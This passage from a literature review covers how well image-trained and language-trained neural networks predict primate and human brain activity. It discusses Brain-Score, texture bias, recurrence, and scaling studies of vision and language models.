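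Feather and colleagues estimate that the best networks reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals on common tests of macaque IT, human visual cortex and mouse visual cortex, but they report clear gaps for hearing, language and the prediction of physical events. They suggest that where models are near this level, researchers need harder datasets more than small gains in scores on existing ones.

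The test can be too easy to pass when data are scarce. With two monkeys, there are at most two brain-to-brain distances, one in each direction, and two model distances. A rank-based test on so few values cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level, so a model could fail only on the comparison of average distances. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can let many models pass, but attribute this to the datasets rather than the test. A stricter version would require evidence that any remaining difference is small.

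Researchers using the test still have to choose a similarity measure, and each measure creates its own version of the test. Feather and colleagues regard this as a strength because it lets researchers examine different kinds of similarity. It also means that, for macaque IT, current networks come close to passing when their activity is used to predict neural responses, but fall short when neural responses are used to predict network activity.

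## Vision: how closely image-trained networks match the ventral stream

By 2014, neuroscientists had accurate models of V1, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles, but they could not predict the responses of V4 or IT nearly as well. Two studies that year found that networks built to recognise objects did much better than earlier models.

### The founding experiments

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while macaques looked at 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces, at many positions, sizes and angles. The researchers chose the backgrounds at random to avoid giving clues to the object.

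The team tested whether networks that recognise objects better also predict IT better. They generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Each had random filter weights and a design that depended on 57 settings, such as the number of layers. Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, recognition accuracy and forward predictivity had a correlation of 0.55. When the team searched for settings that improved recognition, the correlation rose to 0.78. The best networks from that search predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT, but the networks selected for predicting IT did not recognise objects as well.

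Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network by searching for combinations of networks that recognised a separate set of objects. A classifier using its top layer was as accurate as one using the recorded IT sites. The top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The middle layers predicted V4 well. HMAX, an earlier model that neuroscientists had designed to imitate the ventral stream, predicted IT no better than a simple model of V2.

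These results are the original evidence for goal-driven modelling. But all the networks in the search came from one family, so the correlation does not show that every system good at recognising objects will resemble IT. The "ideal observer" from this study, which Cao and Yamins cite, supports the same conclusion.

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with human fMRI and recordings from monkey neurons, using about 90 pictures of isolated objects. It used RSA because some models had millions of units, too many to fit a regression with so few pictures.

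In both species, IT responses form one cluster for animals and people and another for inanimate things, with human and animal faces grouped together. Models that had learned from few or no labelled images did not reproduce this structure. Several grouped the human faces, which looked alike, but none grouped human faces with animal faces. AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, matched IT best, and the match improved from layer to layer.

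No layer of AlexNet reached the noise ceiling for the human data. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached it only by combining AlexNet's features into three new ones, which separated animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. AlexNet thus contained the information needed to make IT's main distinctions, but gave those distinctions less weight than IT does.

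### Which layer matches which area

Later studies confirmed that successive layers tend to match successive visual areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* analysed macaque recordings and found that the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half did, while the reverse was true for IT.

One possible reason is that units in deeper layers combine information from larger parts of the image, as neurons in later visual areas do. But this is also true of untrained networks, and *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) found that all layers of an untrained network matched human IT about equally. In trained networks, the match peaked between half and three quarters of the way through the network and usually fell sharply at the end. The last layers have to sort images into 1,000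 labels, which probably makes them discard similarities between objects that IT preserves.

The training task also affects whether later visual areas match later network layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many visual tasks. V4 usually matched a later layer than V1, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. For several simple tasks, later layers also predicted the neurons about as well as earlier ones, so the choice of a single best layer is rather arbitrary.

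The order that Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found in people looking at photographs also had an exception, a ventral region that matched layers throughout the network. Part of the ventral stream may therefore not correspond to any single network layer.

St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested whether a model needs hierarchical representations to predict brain activity. They trained networks directly on fMRI data from V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers for all four areas, and another had a separate branch for each. The branched network predicted activity accurately without arranging its representations in a hierarchy, though the brain may still process images in stages.

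### How Brain-Score works

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. MIT Quest now develops it with the Swiss university EPFL. According to MIT Quest, researchers upload networks and the platform compares them with neural recordings and human choices from dozens of experimental datasets. The visual benchmarks cover V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour.

To compare a network with the ventral stream, researchers match each visual area to one layer. They usually test every layer on a public set of recordings from the area, choose the one that predicts the recordings best, and use it for the other datasets from that area. If they chose a layer separately for each dataset, networks with more layers would have more chances to get a high score.

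For a typical neural benchmark, the platform fits an encoding model to the chosen layer, summarises the correlations between its predictions and the recordings across sites, and divides the result by the noise ceiling. It then averages the benchmarks for each area and combines the areas and behaviour into an overall score. Some recordings are private, so developers cannot train a network on them or use them to choose a layer. This protection is imperfect because a developer can submit many versions and keep the one that happens to score best.

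Scores in 2026 remain well below the ceiling. The best networks in Muzellec and Kar's comparison explained about half of the variance in IT, only slightly more than the 48.5% reported in 2014. The recordings and methods differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress, but they are consistent with Mineault's account of scores staying flat for ten years. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, also found that neural scores level off as networks grow. Gokce and Schrimpf (2026) still describe current models as far from a perfect match to brain data.

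An average can hide large differences. A network that scores 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40 on the four areas has the same neural average as one that scores 0.45 on each. Within IT, a network that explains half of every neuron's variance can score the same as one that explains all of the variance in half the neurons and none in the rest. Networks may also match the brain well only for certain kinds of images, or only in the first moments of the response.

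### Nine architectures with the same score

To test how much the choice of network matters, Storrs and colleagues compared nine convolutional architectures with fMRI data from 24 people who saw 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.24 million and 138 million parameters. All nine had learned to classify nearly the same photographs.

The researchers first used RSA on each layer without fitting. Training the networks helped less than they expected, and no layer reached even the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. They then reduced each layer to its 100 main dimensions and adjusted the weight of each dimension to fit human IT. Finally, they combined the layers, again fitting the weights. They tested the results on pictures and people they had not used for fitting.

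Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124%. After both steps, all nine architectures did equally well. The depth of a trained and fitted network was not significantly correlated with its score (correlation 0.20, p = 0.61). Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on photographs gives networks many of the features that IT uses, but in the wrong proportions.

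Brain-Score's regressions also reweight features, so small differences in its ranking are weak evidence of which architecture is more like the brain. However, Storrs and colleagues' data had limited power to distinguish the networks. The squared correlation at the noise ceiling was only 0.16, so even a perfect model would have had a correlation of about 0.4 with one person's data. The equality also applies only to convolutional networks with nearly identical training.

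More data may not be enough to identify the right network. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used each model to generate artificial judgements and checked whether the fitting procedure could identify their source. Sometimes a different model fitted better. The experiment concerned behaviour, but the same problem may affect encoding models, which also rely on a fitted linear transformation.

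### Texture or overall form

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) concludes that networks predict activity in visual cortex mainly from local patterns such as fur, bark or brickwork, with little information about how the parts of an object fit together. The paper starts from the observation that improving a network's recognition accuracy does not reliably improve its predictions of neural activity.

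Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with EEG in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They used three versions of each of 200 photographs: the original, the object without its background, and a scrambled version that kept the textures but contained no recognisable object. They showed each version 20 times to 57 people and gave the same images to five networks.

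When people looked at the original photographs, network features from the scrambled versions predicted their EEG almost as well as features from the originals, so information about the objects' overall form added very little. But EEG mixes signals from a large part of the brain, so the result does not show that IT in particular represents texture. Loke and colleagues also used an image network to create the scrambled versions, which may have preserved the features that such networks represent best.

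Bowers and colleagues worried that networks might use texture to predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently and found a bias towards texture in recordings from macaque IT itself. If networks and IT both respond strongly to texture, the similarity between them is real, but it does not explain how people recognise objects by shape.

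IT responds to more than texture, however. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers used two image generators to find pictures that made a neuron respond strongly. One generator tended to produce textures and the other whole objects. The object generator became relatively more effective at later stages of the ventral stream. The generators also differed in design and training, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected the result.

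*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between the texture information in these networks and human perception.

A better test keeps the local patterns the same and changes only their arrangement. Doshi (2025) built pairs of pictures in which the same 16 patches form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network that only detects which patches are present cannot tell the two pictures apart.

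### Gestalt effects and contours

Gestalt psychologists studied how people group separate elements into wholes, for instance when the elements lie close together or continue the same line. Brain-Score includes a benchmark for such effects. In an August 2026 conference paper, Marin Dujmović and colleagues reported that networks with high scores on this benchmark do not support human-like Gestalt processing.

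DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied to the sceptics by turning psychological findings into benchmarks. A benchmark reduces an effect to a score, and a network may score well without the process that produces the effect in people. Researchers still need to vary the stimuli and check whether the effect changes in the network as it does in people.

People can recognise an object from scattered fragments of its outline, an ability called contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares this ability in people and networks, which generalise less well than people do to unfamiliar kinds of images. In an earlier experiment with fragmented pictures, networks that did well on Brain-Score performed below human level even after researchers trained a new linear classifier on their responses to fragments, but like people, they did better with short line segments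 than with dots. Doshi has since found that a network without feedback can show human-like contour integration after further training. The usual failure may therefore come from training on ordinary photographs rather than from the architecture.

### Changes of size

People who see an unfamiliar object once can usually recognise it at a very different size. In *Beyond neural predictivity* (August 2026), Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues used this ability to compare standard networks with an updated HMAX, the hand-designed model that had done poorly in 2014. HMAX processes an image at several scales and combines the results step by step. The updated version has trainable filters and more layers, which raised its recognition accuracy to that of widely used networks.

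Under Brain-Score's usual procedure, the updated HMAX and the standard networks predicted IT about equally well. When the regression was fitted on objects at one size and tested on objects at other sizes, the standard networks' predictions became much worse, but HMAX's did not. Unlike the standard networks, HMAX also matched people's ability to recognise unfamiliar Korean characters at a new size after one example.

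Neurons in V4 respond to a particular curve in an object's outline regardless of the object's size. A further test measured how much each model unit's preferred curve changed with size, with 0 meaning no change. HMAX scored 0.08, which did not differ significantly from V4. The best layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18 scored 0.61 and 0.75, and a vision transformer scored 0.16.

The experiment shows that a standard score can miss a large difference in how networks generalise. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses HMAX's mechanism, because Rodríguez and colleagues both built tolerance to size into the model and trained it to keep its representations consistent across neighbouring scales. A standard network with the same training objective would be a fairer comparison.

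### Recurrence and the later part of the response

Most networks in these comparisons are feedforward, meaning activity passes through them once, from input to output. The ventral stream also has recurrent connections, within areas and from later areas back to earlier ones. Recurrent processing takes time, so its effects should appear mainly in the later part of a neuron's response.

An experiment published in 2019 tested for these effects using 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Two monkeys and 88 people saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it contained. The researchers found 266 "challenge" images on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images on which the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well.

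The team recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and trained classifiers to identify the object from the activity at each moment. For the control images, the classifiers typically became as accurate as the monkeys 115 milliseconds after the image appeared. For the challenge images, this took 145 milliseconds, although the neurons began responding to both kinds at the same time. Most of the delay remained when the researchers equalised basic image properties such as contrast. It also appeared when monkeys viewed the images passively.

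AlexNet explained 44% of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when the solutions to many challenge images emerged. Noise cannot account for the drop, because the estimates were corrected for it at each time point. CORnet, a small recurrent network, predicted the late responses better. So did much deeper feedforward networks, probably because extra layers can perform some of the same steps as repeated passes through one layer.

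The evidence for recurrence is indirect because the researchers did not switch off any recurrent connections. But they also showed a scrambled picture immediately after some images, which should interrupt recurrent processing. At short viewing times, this harmed recognition of the challenge images more than recognition of the control images, as they had predicted.

Most benchmarks use recordings from passive viewing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 networks with IT recordings from two monkeys that either viewed images passively or had to identify the objects. Forward predictivity was slightly lower during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be higher because most of the networks had learned to recognise objects. The reduction was larger for responses at 170 to 200 milliseconds than for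 those at 70 to 100. Reverse predictivity did not differ overall between the two conditions.

IT activity during the task also predicted which images the monkeys would find difficult more accurately than activity during passive viewing did. Fide and colleagues learned how passive responses change during the task and applied the same change to the networks' activity. This improved the networks' predictions of behaviour too, so the networks seem to lack something that the task adds to IT. Fide and colleagues still consider passive recordings useful, because the overall differences were modest and passive recordings capture the early, largely feedforward response well.

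### Models that have only read text

Models trained only on text can predict activity in human visual cortex. Researchers show a person a photograph, give the text model a caption for it, and fit an encoding model that predicts the person's brain activity from the caption's embedding. Some took the success of this method to mean that language has shaped how the brain represents what people see.

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), tested that interpretation by repeating the comparison with macaques. If text models can predict human visual cortex only because language has shaped that cortex, they should fail to predict visual cortex in macaques, which have no language. Four people and six macaques saw the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, the researchers averaged a text model's embeddings of five captions. They compared 16 text models with 13 vision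 models and 10 models trained on both images and text.

| Brain area | Vision models | Text models | Models trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The text models' average scores were almost the same for human high-level visual cortex and macaque IT. Models that scored higher on the human data also tended to score higher on the macaque data, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for the text models. The text models scored low in early visual areas, which makes sense because captions rarely describe edges and fine patterns. These low scores also show that the regression could not fit just any brain response.

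Given the macaque result, a text model's success does not show that language influences visual cortex. Language might still affect human vision in ways that this method does not detect. Conwell and colleagues therefore looked for activity in human high-level visual cortex that they could not predict from macaque IT. The best vision model alone accounted for 18.4% of the variance explained in the analysis, and the best text model alone for 14.6%. If language were the main difference between the species, the text model should have accounted for more. Text models did predict slightly better in some regions, including one that responds to bodies, where Conwell and colleagues do not rule out a specifically human contribution.

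One proposed explanation for why vision and text models converge is that language reflects the structure of the visible world. This fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but the captions offer a simpler explanation. People looked at the photographs to write them, so human vision had already picked out the objects and their relations before the text model received any input. The model's success therefore shows that this information is enough to predict much of the activity in IT, but not how IT extracts that information from an image.

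All 13 vision models learned without labels or text, and they predicted high-level visual cortex as well as the models trained on both images and text did. This weakens Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's suggestion that a model of IT needs training on labelled categories. The unsupervised models available to them in 2014 were much simpler.

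## Whether larger models and more data bring networks closer to the brain

The convergence view predicts that networks will keep becoming more similar to the brain as they get better at hard tasks, but sceptics see no reason to expect this. Researchers can now test the prediction because engineers have made networks far more accurate since 2014, largely by adding parameters, training data and computation.

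### A scaling law for the ventral stream

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many trained networks, that relates performance to a network's size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Most comparisons use networks that different teams built in different ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 image networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images. They used Brain-Score's monkey recordings to measure forward predictivity for V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also measured behavioural similarity, or how closely a network's pattern of object confusions matches that of primates.

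Two curves summarise the results:

neural similarity = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

behavioural similarity = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, and 1 is the highest possible score.

| C | Neural similarity | Behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^6 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^9 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The first thousandfold increase in computation in the table adds 0.12 to neural similarity, and the next adds only 0.04. The formula for neural similarity has a ceiling of 0.48. Behavioural similarity can in principle approach 1, but halving the remaining distance takes about 100,000 times as much computation. A score of 0.9 would require roughly ten billion times the computation in the table's last row. The prediction that networks will eventually match primate behaviour therefore depends on extrapolating far beyond the data, and Gokce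 and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

Training on more images increased similarity to the brain more than adding parameters did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use an amount of computation C is to scale the number of images seen in training as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3. With ten times the computation, a developer would show the network about five times as many images and make it about twice as large. Similarity levels off with either approach, at an estimated score of 0.44 for larger networks and 0.46 to 0.48 for more data.

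Among brain areas, scale raised scores least for V1 and most for IT, and it raised scores for behaviour even more. Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce. Convolutional networks had fairly high scores even before training, while transformers started low and needed many more images to catch up. CORnet, the small recurrent network, also did well with few images but lost its lead as the data grew. With enough training, all the architectures converged on about the same neural score, which was less than half the maximum.

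### More accurate networks that predict IT less well

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, report a decline rather than a plateau: the networks most accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to predict responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well. They compared 135 existing networks with IT recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but at many positions relative to the point it was looking at, so the researchers could map which parts of each picture drove the neurons. One network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted IT responses no better than another with 74.3%. Three IT datasets on Brain-Score showed the same downward trend.

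Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, place the turning point in the Brain-Score data at about 70% accuracy. They also tested hundreds of networks from a public library. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels ImageNet photographs better than people do, predicted IT only as well as a network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with better predictions of IT. No design choice, including size, depth, architecture and the diversity of the training data, explained the differences in IT prediction among the more accurate networks.

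They attribute this to the most accurate networks using different visual features from primates. In the 2023 recordings, IT neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects, and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. The team also ran an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that help identify the object. As networks became more accurate, the image regions they based their decisions on first became more similar to the regions people marked, then less similar.

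To test this explanation, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with a "neural harmonizer", an extra training objective that penalises a network when the pixels that most affect its decision differ from those that people marked. The harmonized networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the other networks did. They had standard architectures, so architecture is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. The benefit may not be as large across the whole of IT, because the recordings came from fewer than 100 neurons in patches of IT that respond most strongly to faces, and people asked what identifies an animal may often mark its face.

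### Growth with size in the human brain

Raugel and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about scale using fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. They trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, and separately varied its size, the length of training and the type of image. As the network grew from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters in three steps, the average encoding score rose from 0.096 to 0.101, then 0.105, then 0.107. Each step made the network about four times as large, but the gain shrank from 0.005 to 0.002. The version with 7 billion parameters had a lower average score of 0.09, but this comes from a separate analysis that may not be comparable.

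The larger networks gained most in areas far from V1, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and hardly at all in V1 and V2. The network also came to match these areas at different points in training. According to Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, the average score reached half its final value after about 2% of training, or 800 million images. Early visual areas reached their own halfway points sooner than this, and prefrontal areas later. Areas farther from V1 tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and time.

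The areas that the network matched last also expand most between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). They tend to be thicker, respond more slowly and have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. Raugel and colleagues suggest that a network's training may therefore mirror some of the development of human vision. But these properties tend to vary together from sensory areas to the prefrontal cortex, so the correlations are largely the same finding. All the recordings came from adults, and data from children would be a much better test.

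To test the effect of image type, the team trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training improved how well all three predicted brain activity, even the one trained on cells. The copy trained on everyday photographs scored highest in most brain areas, including V1.

### Why the three results can all hold

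The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gokce and Schrimpf found that scale improves the match to the brain most in later areas and little in V1, as did Raugel and colleagues. An increase of 0.011 for a network 50 times as large also looks like a curve that is levelling off. Much of that increase came from prefrontal areas, which the monkey recordings do not cover. Each fMRI measurement also pools the activity of many neurons, so a network can get better at predicting the pooled signal without better predicting individual neurons in IT.

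The plateau and the decline are also compatible. Gokce and Schrimpf's formula can only rise or level off, so it could not show a decline. They also related scores to computation among networks trained in similar ways, while Linsley and colleagues related scores to accuracy among networks that engineers had made accurate by many different methods. Some of those methods may have encouraged features that IT lacks.

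The difference in training objectives probably explains less. DINOv3 learns without labels and most of the other networks learned with them, but Gokce and Schrimpf found the same plateau with SimCLR, which also needs no labels. The self-supervised networks in the 2023 comparison showed the decline too.

For IT, the convergence view's prediction held for early networks but failed from around 2020. Its defenders can still attribute the failure to training networks to label photographs. If they are right, a different objective or different training images should improve the match.

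### Training objective and visual diet

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 networks in groups that differed mainly in one factor. The images used in training, which they call the visual diet, had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a network predicted responses in human visual cortex. Architecture made almost no difference, and it didn't matter much whether a network learned from images alone or from images with captions.

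In an earlier comparison, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell and colleagues (2021) did find clear effects of the training task, with networks that learned categories or used self-supervision ranking near the top in similarity to the brain. The training task may therefore matter when the tasks compared are very different, but much less when they all require a network to distinguish the contents of photographs.

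Similar scores can also hide differences between training objectives. The 2024 comparison found that networks with clearly different representations predicted the brain about equally well, and it suggests that the standard methods may be too flexible. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) compared networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data. Their scores were similar, but their layers corresponded to brain areas in very different ways. The layers of CLIP, which learns from captioned images, followed the order of the visual areas, while those of networks trained to classify or segment images departed from that order in unexpected ways.

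Other results support the importance of the training data's content. Variety seems to help, as does similarity to what people normally see. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, training on handwritten digits barely changed the scores, and training only on images of places did worse than training on general photographs at the same scale. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports that a network trained on varied photographs predicted the responses of human brain regions for faces, bodies or places better than the same architecture trained only on faces.

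Training on fine categories may matter little. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort images into as few as eight broad groups matched the brain at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories. They also matched people's judgements of which images look alike better than any other model in the comparison, including leading large models. This appears to conflict with the contravariance principle, because sorting images into eight groups seems easier and should leave more room for unrelated solutions. But the researchers formed the groups by dividing up the embeddings of a pretrained network, so the labels carried over some of what that network had learned.

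Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different networks share a set of dimensions, and that reducing each network to fewer than ten of these had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. This may help explain both the plateau and the success of coarse categories. If so few dimensions account for most of the score, a network might learn them from a fairly simple objective, and learning finer distinctions would add little. In that case, networks would be converging on a few shared dimensions, and there would be no reason to expect steady gains from scale.

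### Larger language models

Language models have grown far more than image networks, and the first results suggested that this made them more similar to the brain. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters to predict the brain activity of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. The average prediction score rose by about 4.4% for each tenfold increase in model size, up to about 30 billion parameters, then stopped rising.

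Antonello and colleagues think the regression caused this plateau. They entered each unit at four delays, so the model with 30 billion parameters, which has 7,168 units in a layer, gave 28,672 features. The next larger model has 9,216 units and gave 36,864 features, more than the roughly 33,000 scans available to fit the weights. Using brain data from ten times as many stories raised the score by 122%, a much larger effect than that of model size. More recordings improve the regression without changing the language model, so raw scores from datasets of different lengths are weak evidence of which model is more like the brain.

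Wider layers might also explain some of the gain below 30 billion parameters, because they give the regression more features. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, controlled for this by using the same number of units from every model, usually 128. They chose units that responded more strongly to sentences than to control material such as lists of non-words, which is how neuroscientists locate the language network in a person. Across eight models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, size no longer reliably predicted brain similarity. The control may underestimate large models' brain similarity if they spread information over more units, although the main results held with different numbers of units.

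Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that predictions stopped improving at a much smaller model size in three families of recent models. In nine people listening to stories, models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse, especially in regions associated with meaning. However, the regressions had only 3,737 scans for training, about a ninth as many as Antonello and colleagues used, so a shortage of data may have hidden any advantage of the larger models. It is safer to conclude that a 3-billion-parameter model is good enough for a dataset of this size.

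Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, by storing their weights less precisely (quantization) or by setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning). Most of the brain-related information in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model apparently survived. The model scored 0.924 before compression, between 0.910 and 0.933 after three kinds of quantization, and 0.907 with half of its weights removed. The paper describes one quantization method, GPTQ, as harmful and heavy pruning as harmless, but this model scored slightly higher after GPTQ (0.910) than after heavy pruning.

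### Longer training

More training text also stops helping early. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their eight models at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens, using five sets of brain recordings. Similarity to the brain's language network hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens and then rose sharply. It peaked at around 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, then levelled off or declined. The models kept getting better at predicting words. This improvement was correlated with brain similarity up to about 2 billion tokens, but the correlation weakened afterwards.

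AlKhamissi and colleagues explain the early peak by distinguishing formal competence (knowledge of grammar and other rules of language) from functional competence (which includes world knowledge and reasoning). Formal competence also levelled off early, and it tracked brain similarity significantly more closely than functional competence did. This makes sense if the language network mainly handles linguistic structure while other brain areas do the reasoning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that at around 10 billion tokens, as models acquired formal competence, a difference suddenly emerged in how well they predicted activity in the left and right sides of the brain.

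Outside the language network, similarity seems to change differently during training. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) found that similarity rose and fell over three phases, but generally increased in areas of the temporal cortex that process meaning. A plateau in the language network therefore doesn't mean that a model has stopped becoming more like the rest of the brain. The choice of training text may matter as well as the amount, since *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) links differences in brain similarity to training data rather than to a language's structural type.

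AlKhamissi and colleagues go further and say that formal competence drives brain similarity. Their evidence is that the two rise together, but this could also happen if both depended on something else that models learn early, such as how to combine a word with its context. The compression experiments give reason to doubt the claim, because compression harmed models' performance on grammar and on the structure of longer texts without consistently lowering their brain similarity. The smallest models kept much of their linguistic ability but predicted the brain poorly.

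## Language: what language models predict in the brain

Language models trained only on text can predict part of the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. Some researchers took early scores near the noise ceiling as evidence that brains and language models work on the same principles. Others reanalysed the same recordings and found that much of the match could come from how researchers had split the data and from features as simple as sentence length.

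### The founding claims

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) made the most influential claim in *The neural architecture of language*. They compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from the language network, which researchers usually call by the names of the scientists who led the original experiments:

| Dataset | Recording | People | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read one sentence at a time |
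| Fedorenko | ECoG | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read one word at a time |
| Blank | fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, heard |

GPT2-XL scored highest and accounted for all of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. The team took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Untrained transformers also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture itself makes a model's computations more like the brain's.

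Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, drew a more limited conclusion from a larger group. They used fMRI and MEG to record the brain activity of 102 people reading 400 unconnected Dutch sentences. Ready-made models differ in many ways, so the researchers trained dozens of small transformers on the same Wikipedia text and tested them at 100 stages of training. Models that predicted words better generally also predicted brain responses better, with a correlation of 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. But the most accurate models, which predicted 46% of words correctly, predicted brain responses significantly less well than models with an accuracy of 43% (for MEG) or 32% (for fMRI).

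The scores were small because single recordings are very noisy. A middle layer reached 0.048 for fMRI and 0.041 for MEG, compared with estimated noise ceilings of 0.060 and 0.020. The MEG score probably exceeds its ceiling because Caucheteux and King estimated the ceiling from other people's responses, which tends to make it too low.

### Whether deeper layers match later responses

In the MEG recordings, visual features of the words predicted activity in V1 best after about 100 milliseconds. The extra contribution of word embeddings peaked at around 400 milliseconds, and that of contextual embeddings at about one second.

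Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, looked for such an order across the layers of a single model. They recorded ECoG from nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. For each electrode, they fitted separate encoding models for all 48 layers of GPT2-XL, at 25-millisecond steps from two seconds before to two seconds after each word began. They then found the delay at which each layer predicted best.

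In the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, predictions of brain activity from deeper layers peaked later. For words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly, layer depth and delay had a correlation of 0.85. An area near auditory cortex showed no clear order, but the correlation was 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas further forward in the temporal lobe. Llama 2 gave similar results. The embeddings also captured the timing better than hand-built descriptions of speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. Goldstein and colleagues issued a corrected version in April 2026, which is the better source for exact figures.

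The fitting procedure does not force the layers into this order, so the order supports the comparison. But the 48 layers are not independent observations. Each layer makes a limited change to the one before, so neighbouring layers have similar embeddings and should peak at similar times. Any smooth drift along the layers can then produce a high correlation, and the very small p-values make the result look more certain than it is. The agreement between two models and across three brain areas is better evidence.

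Other studies have looked for a hierarchy across brain regions instead of over time. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) examined attention heads, the transformer components that bring in information from other words. Different heads best predicted different parts of the language network, and the pattern varied gradually with a head's layer and how much context it used. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models with fMRI recordings and concluded that better models develop a more brain-like hierarchy.

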